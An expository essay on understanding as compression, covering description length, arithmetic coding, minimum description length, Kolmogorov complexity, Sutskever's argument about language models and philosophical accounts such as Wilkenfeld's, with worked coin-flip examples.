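# Understanding as Compression, and Description Length as a Measure of It

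## What are compression and description length?

Compression means rewriting information in fewer symbols. Any saving comes from regularity in the original. A long report can be shortened a lot because words and phrases recur in it, while a page of random digits can hardly be shortened at all. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have built a theory of learning on this observation. Grünwald argues in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that if learning means finding regularity, and every regularity permits a shorter description, then the more we can compress some data, the more we have learned about them. Many computer scientists and some philosophers go further and hold that understanding is a form of compression. Wilkenfeld argues this for human understanding in *Understanding as Compression*. One of his simplest examples is a long string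 that alternates between 0 and 1. Someone who sees the pattern can remember that the string alternates and starts with 0, instead of memorising every digit.

We can measure how much shorter the rule is than the string in bits. A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, and can carry the answer to one yes-or-no question. A code assigns a string of bits to each thing someone might want to describe, so that a reader can turn the bits back into the thing. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given code. For example, if someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads and 100 tails, recording each flip in order, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, takes 1,000 bits.

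Compression is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly, and lossy if only an approximation can. The summary "900 heads in 1,000 flips" takes about ten bits and is lossy, because it doesn't show which flips came up tails. The JPEG format for pictures and MP3 for sound are also lossy. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) explains that they discard detail that human eyes and ears barely register. The theory of description length uses lossless codes, the only kind that Grünwald's definition of a code allows. The ten-bit summary is still useful in that theory because it can form the first part of a lossless description.

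### Why likely events get short codes

Suppose messages consist of the letters a, b and c, where a appears half the time and b and c each appear a quarter of the time. A code could use two bits for every letter, but a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11 averages 1.5 bits per letter. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a stream of bits into letters without separators. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, the stream 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

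Codes in which no codeword begins another are prefix codes, and they have a fixed budget. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword may start with 0, which removes half of all possible bit strings. The codeword 10 removes a further quarter. In general a codeword of ℓ bits uses up a share 2^−ℓ of the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. This constraint is the Kraft inequality. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so any set of probabilities can double as a plan for dividing up the codewords: give an event of probability *p* the share *p*, and its codeword has length

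ℓ = −log₂ *p*.

This quantity is the surprisal of the event. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. A one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten bits, and a certain event takes none. Grünwald calls the match between codes and probabilities the most important observation of his tutorial. He also presents the information inequality, which states that if events occur with the probabilities *p*, no code has a shorter average length than the one that matches *p*.

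Choosing a code also means, in effect, betting on what will happen, whether or not the person choosing it believes in any probabilities. Under a code built for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a head takes 0.152 bits and a tail 3.32 bits. The record with 900 heads then takes about 469 bits, less than half its literal length of 1,000 bits. But a record with 500 heads would take about 1,737 bits, far more than writing it out, because giving short codewords to some sequences leaves only long ones for the rest.

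### Arithmetic coding

Nobody can send 0.152 of a binary digit, so a code that handled the flips one at a time would use at least one bit for each and compress nothing. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole sequence as a single number. *Arithmetic Coding* (Roweis, 2005) describes the procedure as repeatedly dividing the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probability of each possible next symbol.

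For the biased coin, heads takes the lower nine-tenths of the current interval and tails takes the top tenth. If the first flip is heads, the interval shrinks to 0–0.9. A second head shrinks it to 0–0.81. If the third flip is tails, the interval becomes the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. Its width, 0.081, is the probability of the three flips together, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1. The sender then transmits a binary fraction that stays inside this interval whatever digits follow. The five bits 11000 work because they represent 0.75, and further digits can't raise it past 0.78125. The receiver, who knows the same probabilities, repeats the divisions and checks at each stage which part contains 0.75, recovering heads, heads, tails.

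The surprisals of those three flips add up to 3.6 bits, so five bits is slightly wasteful. But the waste occurs once per message rather than once per flip, and Qin and Zhang put it at less than two bits for a message of any length. The full record of 1,000 flips therefore takes about 470 bits. The waste is so small that most writers ignore it and treat the sum of the surprisals as the code length.

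The probabilities need not stay at 0.9 and 0.1. They can change at every step and depend on everything sent so far, as long as the receiver can compute the same values. Any method of predicting the next symbol therefore becomes a lossless compressor when combined with an arithmetic coder, and the file is shorter when the method gives higher probability to the symbols that actually occur. Howard and Vitter (1991), in *Practical Implementations of Arithmetic Coding*, describe the technique as nearly optimal and compatible with almost any probabilistic model, and consider slowness its main disadvantage. Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) note in *Why We Care About Understanding*.

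### Two-part description length

The 469 bits don't include the fact that the coin favours heads nine to one, which the receiver must know to decode the message. Grünwald gives an extreme example of this kind of omission. After seeing the data, anyone can devise a code that writes that exact sequence as the single digit 1 and has no codeword for anything else. The record then takes one bit, but only because the code itself contains the record. For the count to be meaningful, sender and receiver must either fix the code before they see the data or include its description in the message.

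The minimum description length principle (MDL) takes the second course. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, partly under the influence of work by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov; Chris Wallace and his co-workers had been developing a close relative, the minimum message length principle, since 1968. In its original, two-part form MDL directs us to choose, for data D, the model M that minimises

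L(M) + L(D|M).

The model code length, L(M), is the number of bits needed to state the model or its rules, so it is small when the rules are compact. The data code length, L(D|M), is the number of bits needed to state the data given the model. It equals the sum of the surprisals under that model, so it is small when the model predicts the data well.

For the coin, L(D|M) is the 469 bits already found, and L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the bias. The number of heads could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating the bias exactly takes just under ten bits. That is more precision than 1,000 flips justify, because they are barely enough to distinguish a bias of 0.90 from one of 0.91. The sender and receiver can instead agree to divide the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal slots. The sender then names a slot, which takes five bits, and both use its midpoint as the bias. The midpoint of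 the slot containing 0.9 is about 0.89, and coding the flips with 0.89 instead of 0.9 adds less than one bit to L(D|M). The whole description takes roughly 474 bits.

Grünwald's general rule is that with *n* observations the right precision is of the order of 1/√*n*, so describing a model with *k* adjustable numbers, or parameters, takes about (*k*/2) log₂ *n* bits plus a small constant. For one parameter and 1,000 flips, the first term is 4.98 bits. Some rounding is unavoidable because, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains, a parameter on a continuous scale has no code until somebody fixes a finite precision.

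Counting the bits needed to state each parameter keeps MDL from favoring models that merely fit accidents. Consider a model with two biases, one for flips that follow a head and one for flips that follow a tail (a first-order Markov chain). Suppose that, by luck, 14 of the 100 tails came directly after another tail, where independent flips would give 10 on average. The two-bias model then shortens the data part by about 1.3 bits, but its second parameter takes about five bits to state, so the total goes up. A chain that looks back five flips has 2⁵ = 32 biases, which together take around 159 bits, so it would have to shorten the data part by more than 150 bits to be worth using. A chain that looks back over all 999 earlier flips assigns the observed sequence a probability of 1, which reduces the data part to zero bits, but stating that chain requires stating the whole sequence.

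| Model | Model code length (bits) | Data code length (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One bias | about 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Two biases, after heads and after tails | about 10 | 468 | 478 |
| The whole sequence as the model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The figures omit the few bits that tell the receiver which kind of model to expect. The first and last rows have the same total for opposite reasons. The fair-coin model has no content and predicts nothing, while the last model is just a copy of the record. Neither captures the one regularity in these flips, that the coin lands heads about nine times in ten.

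Much the same happens when fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through any *n* points, but it usually does badly on fresh points from the same source. Statisticians call this overfitting. MDL selects a curve with fewer coefficients and some remaining error. Grünwald presents this preference for simpler models as a strategy for drawing conclusions from limited data, and denies that it rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. As data accumulate, MDL will select more complex models if the data support them.

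The weak point of the two-part version is L(M), because a given model may be short in one code for models and long in another. The data part doesn't have this problem, since the only sensible code for it is the one based on surprisal. Grünwald therefore calls this version "crude" and goes on to present a refined one that assigns a single code to a whole family of models. The theory has kept growing since, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, present it as a generalisation of both penalised-likelihood and Bayesian statistics. Wilkenfeld nonetheless adopts the crude version for his account of understanding, and it has the advantage of counting the length of the model separately from the length of the data given the model.

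### The prequential code

Stating parameters one by one becomes impractical when there are very many. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a neural network with a million parameters, at the usual 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits to describe before any data is encoded. The prequential code avoids this by sending only the data, item by item, and predicting each item with a model trained on the items already sent. The receiver has those items too, so she can train an identical model and decode the next one. The two parties need to agree in advance only on the learning method. The name, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who published a paper on the approach in 1984, the same year Rissanen brought such codes into MDL.

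For the coin, we can use Laplace's rule to learn from the flips. It adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the flips seen so far and uses the resulting frequency as the next prediction. Before the first flip, this gives heads a probability of 1/2, so either result takes one bit to encode. If the first flip is heads, the predicted probability of heads rises to 2/3, and a second head takes 0.58 bits. A third head in a row would take 0.42 bits. After 100 flips with 90 heads, the prediction is 91/102, or 0.892, and a head takes 0.16 bits, close to the 0.152 bits needed by someone who knew the bias from the start. The imaginary flips keep the predicted probabilities above zero. Raw frequencies would give tails a probability of zero after two opening heads, and the first tail would then take infinitely many bits.

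Over the full 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule uses about 474 bits, whatever the order of the 900 heads and 100 tails. The code never states the bias, but its total still exceeds 469 bits by about five, which is very nearly the number the two-part code used to state the bias. For well-behaved families of models, Grünwald gives the same leading term, (*k*/2) log₂ *n*, for both codes. The prequential code needs the extra bits because the model is still learning, and its early predictions, based on little data, are poor. A plot of the bits used for each flip, averaged over many such records, starts at one bit and falls towards 0.469, and the area between the curve and that final level is the number of extra bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area, for models in general, to estimate the description length of the final model alone.

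The code makes each prediction before the outcome is known, so memorising earlier flips helps with the next one only if they contain a pattern. Grünwald describes the scheme as "honest" because the data that test a prediction played no part in producing it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Coin models can capture only one kind of regularity, a bias toward heads or tails. A record that repeats heads then tails 500 times takes at least 1,000 bits to encode under any single bias, although a few words are enough to describe it. The most general description language is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops, on a chosen universal computer. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. For the alternating string, the program amounts to "print 10 five hundred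 times", and a string a thousand times longer needs only a bigger number in the same program. For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly do little more than list the flips. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most one string in 2^*k* can be shortened by more than *k* bits. The chance of shortening a random string by more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. Kolmogorov complexity is not a practical tool, because no program can compute it for every string and its value depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. Practical MDL therefore uses weaker description languages, such as the set of all biased coins or all polynomials, in which one can find the shortest description. Grünwald concedes that some regular sequences will go uncompressed as a result.

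### Language models and the two code lengths

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Today's language models are neural networks. They convert the text into long lists of numbers and pass these through a series of layers, each of which combines and transforms the numbers it receives. The weights are adjustable numbers that determine how each layer does this, and large models have billions of them. Training uses a large amount of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

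A language model is trained to reduce its loss, which is the average surprisal per token. The loss is therefore a code length, the number of bits per token that an arithmetic coder would need if it took its probabilities from the model. Many programs report the loss in natural logarithms, and multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits. Blier and Ollivier state that, for networks that classify images, minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising the description length of the labels. Qin and Zhang apply this identity to language models token by token.

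A finished model's loss on a text corresponds to L(D|M). This measure applies when the receiver already has the model, including its weights, so it excludes the bits needed to describe them. Adding up the losses over a whole training run instead gives a prequential code length for the training text, provided that each passage appears only once and the network predicts it before learning from it. This length includes the extra bits needed to encode the text while the network is still learning.

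Very different models can therefore have a low loss on known text. Two programs might both predict the 1,000-digit alternating string without error, one by applying the rule and the other by reading from a stored list of the digits. L(D|M) is zero for both, but L(M) is small for the first and about 1,000 bits for the second. Loss on those 1,000 digits can't distinguish the programs, although only the first can predict digit 1,001.

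The sum of the two lengths does not always show the difference. If the coin record ran to a million flips with the same proportion of heads, the bias would warrant about ten bits of precision, and the flips themselves would take about 469,000 bits. A long-winded statement of the bias that used 500 bits would increase the total by only about 0.1%.

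## Why do many computer scientists equate understanding with compression?

The two programs for the alternating string print the same digits, but only the short one contains a rule that explains them. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) expressed this idea as a slogan: "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He had helped originate Kolmogorov complexity four decades earlier, and here he applied it to science and mathematics as a whole.

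### Chaitin's dictum

Chaitin treats a theory as a computer program and the facts it explains as the program's output. Any finite set of facts has at least one theory, because a program can print them out in full, but such a program explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains.

Chaitin finds the idea in Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686. Leibniz observed that for any finite set of points, even random ones, some equation passes through them all, but that the equation for random points will be extremely complex. In 1932 the mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded from this that if laws may be as complex as we like, it means nothing to say that something obeys a law. Weyl saw no easy way to measure a law's complexity, but Chaitin measures it by the number of bits in the program.

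One reader objected that people understood things before computers existed. Chaitin replied that they did, but couldn't measure how well, as we now can by the degree of compression. His view also implies that some facts can't be understood, such as the bits of the halting probability Ω, the chance that a program whose bits come from coin tosses will eventually stop. He proved that determining *N* bits of Ω requires a theory of *N* bits, so no theory of Ω is shorter than the bits it determines. The theorem holds however we define understanding. Chaitin proposes defining it as compression, and he supports that proposal with examples rather than a proof.

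### Solomonoff and Hutter on ideal prediction

A short theory of past facts would be of little use if it failed tomorrow. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction connects short programs with successful prediction. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines its central quantity by imagining a universal computer that receives fair coin flips as its program. The universal probability of a string *x*, written ξ(*x*), is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ, so

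ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, each counted only up to the bit at which *x* is complete. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. After a long run of 1010..., the short program that repeats "10" outweighs the longer ones that print the same digits and then switch to something else, and the prediction is that the pattern will continue.

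Suppose the data come from some random process μ that a program can compute, and the shortest such program has K(μ) bits. That program contributes to the sum with a weight of about 2^−K(μ), so ξ(*x*) never falls below roughly that share of the true probability μ(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μ(*x*) + K(μ) + a constant.

A coder who uses ξ therefore needs at most about K(μ) more bits than one who knew the process from the start, however long the data run. If the shortest description of the process is 1,000 bits long, not knowing it adds at most about 1,000 bits in total. Solomonoff also proved that the total expected squared difference between ξ's predictions and the true probabilities is finite, so the predictions converge to those probabilities. This is the firmest result behind equating compression with understanding, and it assumes only that the source is computable.

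Hutter added decision-making to Solomonoff's theory. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses the theory's probabilities to choose the actions with the highest expected future reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter gives what he calls strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its major drawback is that no computer can run it. People still took AIXI as a reason to work on compression. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015), for example, concludes from AIXI that general data compression is the way to general intelligence.

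The Hutter Prize has made this a contest since 2006. It rewards new records in the lossless compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia, which was 100 megabytes at first and has been one gigabyte since 2020. The size of an entry includes the program that unpacks it, so L(M) counts as well as L(D|M). A language model with a billion weights at 16 bits each would fill two gigabytes, twice the size of the text, so it could compete only by using a prequential code. Qin and Zhang leave out L(M) and count only the bits needed for each new item, because they want to measure how much a tool or a search engine adds to a language model. They score each component by the average number of bits it saves.

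### Curiosity as compression progress

Solomonoff's predictor takes whatever data arrive. Children and scientists also choose what to observe, and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains that choice by compression too. His artificial agent stores its whole history of actions and observations, and uses part of its computing time to look for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A learning algorithm then selects the actions expected to bring the most such reward.

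An observer who at first expects a fair coin shortens the record with 900 heads by about 526 bits when he learns the bias, and this saving is his reward. After that he can learn nothing more from the coin, so he loses interest. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer when the observer can describe them briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter, which makes interestingness the first derivative of beauty.

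This explains why a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally dull. The dark room is perfectly predictable and the noise is unpredictable, so an agent can make no compression progress on either, even though the noise has a very high surprisal. Schmidhuber's main example of compression progress is physics. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly reduces the bits needed to record falling apples, and Einstein's theory saved more bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions.

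Schmidhuber extends the idea as far as music, jokes and even consciousness, which he describes as a by-product of an agent having an efficient internal symbol for itself. He says his principles explain these things "at least qualitatively", but nothing in the framework measures them. His approach depends on his stated assumption that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help predict the future.

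### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, applied these ideas to language models in 2023, in interviews and in a talk called *An Observation on Generalization*. Queloz and Beckmann collect his main statements. His reasoning has five steps.

1. A network that learns to predict the next word learns to compress text. This is a theorem, which follows from the match between probabilities and code lengths.
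2. Text is, in Sutskever's phrase, a "projection of the world onto text", so predicting it well requires a model of whatever produced it. This is a conjecture.
3. A good enough compressor must extract all the structure that different parts of its data share. This is a theorem about the shortest possible program and a conjecture about any other compressor.
4. Large trained networks come close enough to the shortest program for the third step to apply to them. This is a conjecture.
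5. A network that has extracted this structure understands what the text is about. This is a philosophical claim, which no theorem about code lengths can settle.

Sutskever supports the second step with the example of a detective story whose last page is about to name the murderer. A reader who knows only that butlers are often guilty in such books will usually guess wrong. To predict the name reliably, the reader has to follow the facts, lies and motives of the particular case. Sutskever says that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

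The example is persuasive about the murderer's name, but that one word contributes very little to the score. With ten equally likely suspects, the name takes 3.3 bits. A novel of 500,000 characters, coded at one bit per character, takes 500,000 bits, so solving the murder shortens the encoded novel by less than a thousandth of one per cent. A network could compress novels very well and still be bad at solving murders. The argument is stronger for a compressor near the limit of possible compression, which already exploits the easier patterns in spelling, grammar and style and can improve only by working out who did it.

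For the third step Sutskever appeals to conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it receives X as free input. If X is an English novel and Y its French translation, K(Y|X) is much smaller than K(Y), because the plot, the characters and most of the meaning are already in X. A standard theorem states that

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X),

up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved. The shortest program for the pair therefore uses everything in X that helps to shorten Y, and nobody has to specify in advance which parts of X will help. This is why, on Sutskever's view, training on a huge mass of general text can help with a task that the text never sets out to teach. He concludes that a compressor that does really well "must extract all the hidden secrets" in the data.

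The theorem, however, concerns a program that no general method can find. It doesn't establish how much of the shared structure a compressor will miss if its output is, say, 10% longer than the minimum. The missing part could be the motives in the detective story. Support for the fourth step therefore has to come from experiments with actual networks.

### Zhang and Liu's theory of machine understanding

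More recently, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, argue that a network that minimises description length will form representations that people can interpret. They design a network, the Spectrum VAE, for which they can calculate the description length. Its encoder turns each item, such as a picture, into a list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the item from the list. The encoder sets every number below a threshold to zero and caps every number above an upper bound. The positions still above zero are the item's spiking pattern. In one example, an encoder that produces 16 numbers per item processes 10,000 items. Half of the items spike at positions 2 and 3 and the other half at positions 2 and 9, so only two patterns occur.

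The compression is lossy, with a limit U on the error. The decoder may miss the original by up to U/2, and Zhang and Liu then round the spiking values to a grid just fine enough to add no more than another U/2. The complexity of a pattern P, written |P|, is the smallest number of grid points that will do. With *M* patterns in use, the description length is

log₂(|P₁| + |P₂| + ... + |P_M|),

which is the number of bits needed to pick one grid point from all the patterns together. Two patterns with 512 points each give ten bits per item. The minimum description length is the lowest value that any Spectrum VAE within the error limit can reach. Fewer patterns and coarser grids both reduce it.

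Zhang and Liu prove two theorems for an ideal network that stays within the error limit on every possible item. Let E be the smallest number of points that could represent all the data to within U by any method. They first prove that the minimum description length is never below log₂ E. The decoded grid points already represent the data to within U, so there cannot be fewer than E of them. They then prove that a network reaches the minimum exactly when it has the fewest wasted grid points, counting both those that no item uses and those in use beyond the E that would suffice. This follows by subtraction because E is fixed, and Zhang and Liu call the proof trivial.

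Neither theorem refers to understanding. Zhang and Liu claim that at the minimum each spiking pattern represents at most one class of data, and they argue for this from a drawing of two separate discs. Neighbouring grid points must decode to nearby outputs, so a single pattern can't span both discs. The argument is reasonable for data that fall into well-separated clumps, but it gives no reason to expect the clumps to match categories a person would recognise, and in the drawing itself two patterns share one disc. The paper contains no experiments. Its description length also leaves out the weights of both networks, on the ground that they become negligible once the model has processed enough data. If a decoder relied on an enormous stored list, the list would therefore add nothing to the description length, and the measure could not be used to distinguish that decoder from one with compact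 rules.

### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that compressing the past does not ensure coping with the future. The shortest program for past situations drops everything those situations didn't require, including things that new situations may require. He compares it to a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have maximised her candy intake so far, and who would therefore be badly prepared for the rest of her life.

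His technical example uses points on a line, each labelled true or false. The training data are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if *x* is greater than 0". This rule mislabels a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the new point right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

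Chollet builds this into a measure of how much generalisation a task demands. Write S for the shortest program that performs well enough on the new situations and T for the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

K(S|T) / K(S),

the share of the new solution that the old one doesn't supply. If T already works on the new situations, the difficulty is zero, and on Chollet's definition success at the task shows no intelligence. "Intelligence is not curve-fitting", he concludes.

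The three points show that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer programs generally do better. If the label at −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have predicted it correctly and copying the nearer stored label would have given the wrong answer. Chollet's argument also targets a single shortest program for *behaviour*, which need not retain its observations. Schmidhuber's agent, by contrast, keeps its entire raw history and can reinterpret it when it observes something new. Solomonoff's predictor uses every program that fits the data rather than only the shortest, including the one that copies the nearer label, and gives longer programs less weight.

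Another reply is to put the future data into the objective. Queloz and Beckmann, who do not present this as an answer to Chollet, propose that someone who wants to understand a domain should look for the model that minimises

L(D_future|M) + λL(M),

where λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. With the point at −0.1 included in the future data, and λ not too large, the longer program wins. But nobody has the future data, so in practice learners minimise the same sum for past data, and Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that they may then pick up superficial correlations that do not last. Raising λ guards against models that fit accidents, but in Chollet's example it would only strengthen the preference for the wrong rule.

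Much of the objection therefore stands, even after the reply. Compression of the past is evidence of understanding only to the extent that the future comes from the same source. Solomonoff's theorem assumes that it does, and Schmidhuber assumes that this holds in realistic worlds. Chollet is interested in the cases where that assumption helps little. He has continued to debate compression and understanding publicly, including in an exchange on X that involved Grégoire Delétang, whose group measured how well language models compress data.

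## How do philosophers define understanding as compression?

Chaitin's measure compares a theory with the facts it explains, and gives the same result whoever holds the theory. Philosophers usually ask instead what a person who understands a subject has that others lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* mentions a student who merely memorises facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little. One answer is that people who understand can derive many facts from few assumptions. Philosophers of science have defended versions of this answer since the 1970s, and Wilkenfeld later restated it in terms of description length.

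### Unificationism

In the 1960s the standard account of scientific explanation was Carl Hempel's, on which we explain why a metal bar rusted by deducing that it did from the bar's composition, the moisture in the air and a law that connects them. Hempel distrusted talk of understanding, because bad explanations can also give people the feeling that they understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Friedman (1974) replied in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that knowledge has a psychological side too, since it requires belief, but few people think that makes knowledge merely subjective.

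Friedman proposed that a law explains other laws when it reduces the number of laws we have to accept independently. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules yields both the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume and the law for how fast it diffuses. We then have to accept only one theory instead of two separate laws.

Laws are hard to count because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman's theory therefore counts only laws that are *independently acceptable*, meaning roughly that we could have grounds for accepting one without already having grounds for the other. Philip Kitcher found counterexamples to the formal version of the theory, and Gemes (1994) revises it to avoid them in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*. *Explanation = Unification?* also answers Kitcher, but raises serious objections to how Friedman uses independent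 acceptability. Description length avoids the original counting problem, because two laws joined by "and" take about as many bits as the same two laws stated separately.

In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (Kitcher, 1989), Kitcher credits Friedman with redirecting his thinking, but he counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is a template that scientists can fill in for many cases. The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and so leaves us with fewer kinds of fact to accept without explanation. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert developed a related theory in 1994. Queloz and Beckmann summarise it as the view that we understand a range of phenomena by finding a way to explain them all from fewer separate assumptions.

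Explanation has a direction, which is a well-known difficulty for such theories. From the height of a tower and the angle of the sun we can deduce the length of its shadow, and from the shadow and the angle we can deduce the height. Most people would say that only the first deduction explains anything. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (Barnes, 1992) argues that Kitcher's theory cannot account for this kind of difference. Description length has the same problem, since knowing the height shortens a record of the shadow by about as many bits as knowing the shadow shortens a record of the height.

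### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld keeps the unificationists' central idea but doesn't require that understanding consist of arguments. He defines one person as understanding an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has a "representation/process pair" that can generate more useful information about the object from an accurate representation with a smaller description length.

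The object of understanding can be anything, such as an event, a person, a painting or a theory. The representation is what the person who understands it has stored, and the process is her way of unpacking it, much as a computer needs both a compressed file and a program to open it. The context determines which information is useful. Reciting the fonts in a logic textbook does not help a student in a logic exam. Someone who understands logic well enough to pass a course may not understand it well enough to chair a logic programme. She also has to be able to tell which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld measures the length with the two-part version of MDL.

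Wilkenfeld includes "accurate" partly because he has argued elsewhere that accuracy improves understanding, but he is willing to drop the word. He still needs some limit on false output, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Without a limit, a person who stored one short contradiction could generate every truth, along with every falsehood.

Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood understanding can tolerate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out cases on both sides. Catherine Elgin points out that Copernicus was wrong to think the Earth's orbit is circular, yet his theory greatly advanced understanding. Duncan Pritchard describes a man who blames an arsonist for a house fire that faulty wiring caused, and who plainly doesn't understand why his house burned down. Two-part description length handles the first case well. A circular orbit is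 a short model that leaves errors to record, and Kepler's ellipse leaves smaller ones, so the measure can give a false theory partial credit. The second case is harder, because "an arsonist did it" may account for the ashes as briefly as "the wiring did it". Until the data include something like a burnt fuse box, the only objection to the arson theory is the requirement that understanding be accurate.

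### The logician and the student

Wilkenfeld takes his main example from his own experience of logic. Just after cramming for an exam, his students might be able to recite more facts about first-order logic than he can, such as a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws. He hasn't memorised the derivation, because he can rebuild it from basic facts, rules and rules of thumb.

The same applies to a soundness proof, which shows that a system of logical rules never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A logician remembers that the proof uses induction on the length of a derivation, which means assuming that all shorter derivations preserve truth and showing that adding one more step does too. She also remembers the system's rules and what its symbols mean. With these she can check each rule in turn and write out the proof, probably in different words each time.

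A graduate student in the year below Wilkenfeld memorised a whole soundness proof instead, so that he could write it down as fast as possible in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, he would have been stuck. The logician would get stuck too if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she can produce far more of the proof from each thing she has to remember.

Description length captures only part of the logician's advantage. A very short program could also find a soundness proof by listing every possible formal proof in order of length until it reached one that ended in the right theorem. The program would need only axioms, rules and a statement of the theorem, which might take fewer bits than her strategies. But it would run for longer than anyone could wait. Many of her strategies save time instead of bits, so the definition needs a limit on how long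 the process may take. Wilkenfeld supplies one only indirectly, by asking what would actually enable a person to reconstruct the information.

### Objections and replies

One commentator suggested to Wilkenfeld that usefulness alone explains his examples, and that understanding could equally well be defined as useful knowledge. He replies that people who understand something can apply what they have to new cases. Someone who can derive one new consequence of a mathematical theory understands it less well than someone who can produce whole new proofs. He concludes that understanding depends on the ratio of the information a person can produce to the information she has stored, and that anyone who accepts this has accepted the compression account.

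The reply shows that useful knowledge is not enough, but a ratio is a poor measure. Suppose Ann stores 10 principles and derives 100 facts from them, while Ben stores 200 principles and derives 1,000 facts. Ann's ratio is twice as good, yet Ben can answer ten times as many questions. The two-part sum gives a more sensible result. If the context calls for all 1,000 facts, Ann must memorise the 900 she can't derive. Assuming every fact or principle takes up the same space, her total is 910 items and Ben's is 200. If the context calls only for the 100 facts Ann can derive, she needs just her 10 principles and does better than Ben.

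Another objection is that some compression is trivial. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a student could learn a quick rule for the run and memorise the rest by rote. He would have less to memorise but wouldn't understand the proof any better. Wilkenfeld answers that his definition is about persons, and that it would be extremely surprising if any person could encode a proof that way. He thinks the shortcuts people do use generally bring some understanding. For example, someone who knows that the next patch of Picasso's *The Old Guitarist* is probably blue has noticed something important about the painting.

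This is his least convincing reply, because it depends on a fact about human memory that could have been different. It also makes the definition hard to apply to machines. Wilkenfeld calls symbol patterns "a fine way for a computer to encode a proof", and would count it in his theory's favour if understanding turned out to be characteristically human. A machine that compressed in ways no person could use would then not understand, however much it could do. If we instead judge each system by the shortcuts it can use itself, the symbol trick counts as understanding for a computer and the objection applies again. Wilkenfeld could have answered the objection equally well for people and machines with his own point about new cases. The trick shortens only one proof, so it saves almost nothing across a wide range of proofs.

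The definition might also seem to penalise people with excellent memories, who have no need to compress. Wilkenfeld replies that a person can store the same information in both compressed and uncompressed form. He has memorised the multiplication table up to 12, but he understands multiplication because he can also work out products by repeated addition. The reply is right, but it requires a small change to the definition. If everything in a person's head counted towards the length, memorising the table would count as making his understanding worse. The definition must therefore measure only the shortest representation he has that is good enough for the job.

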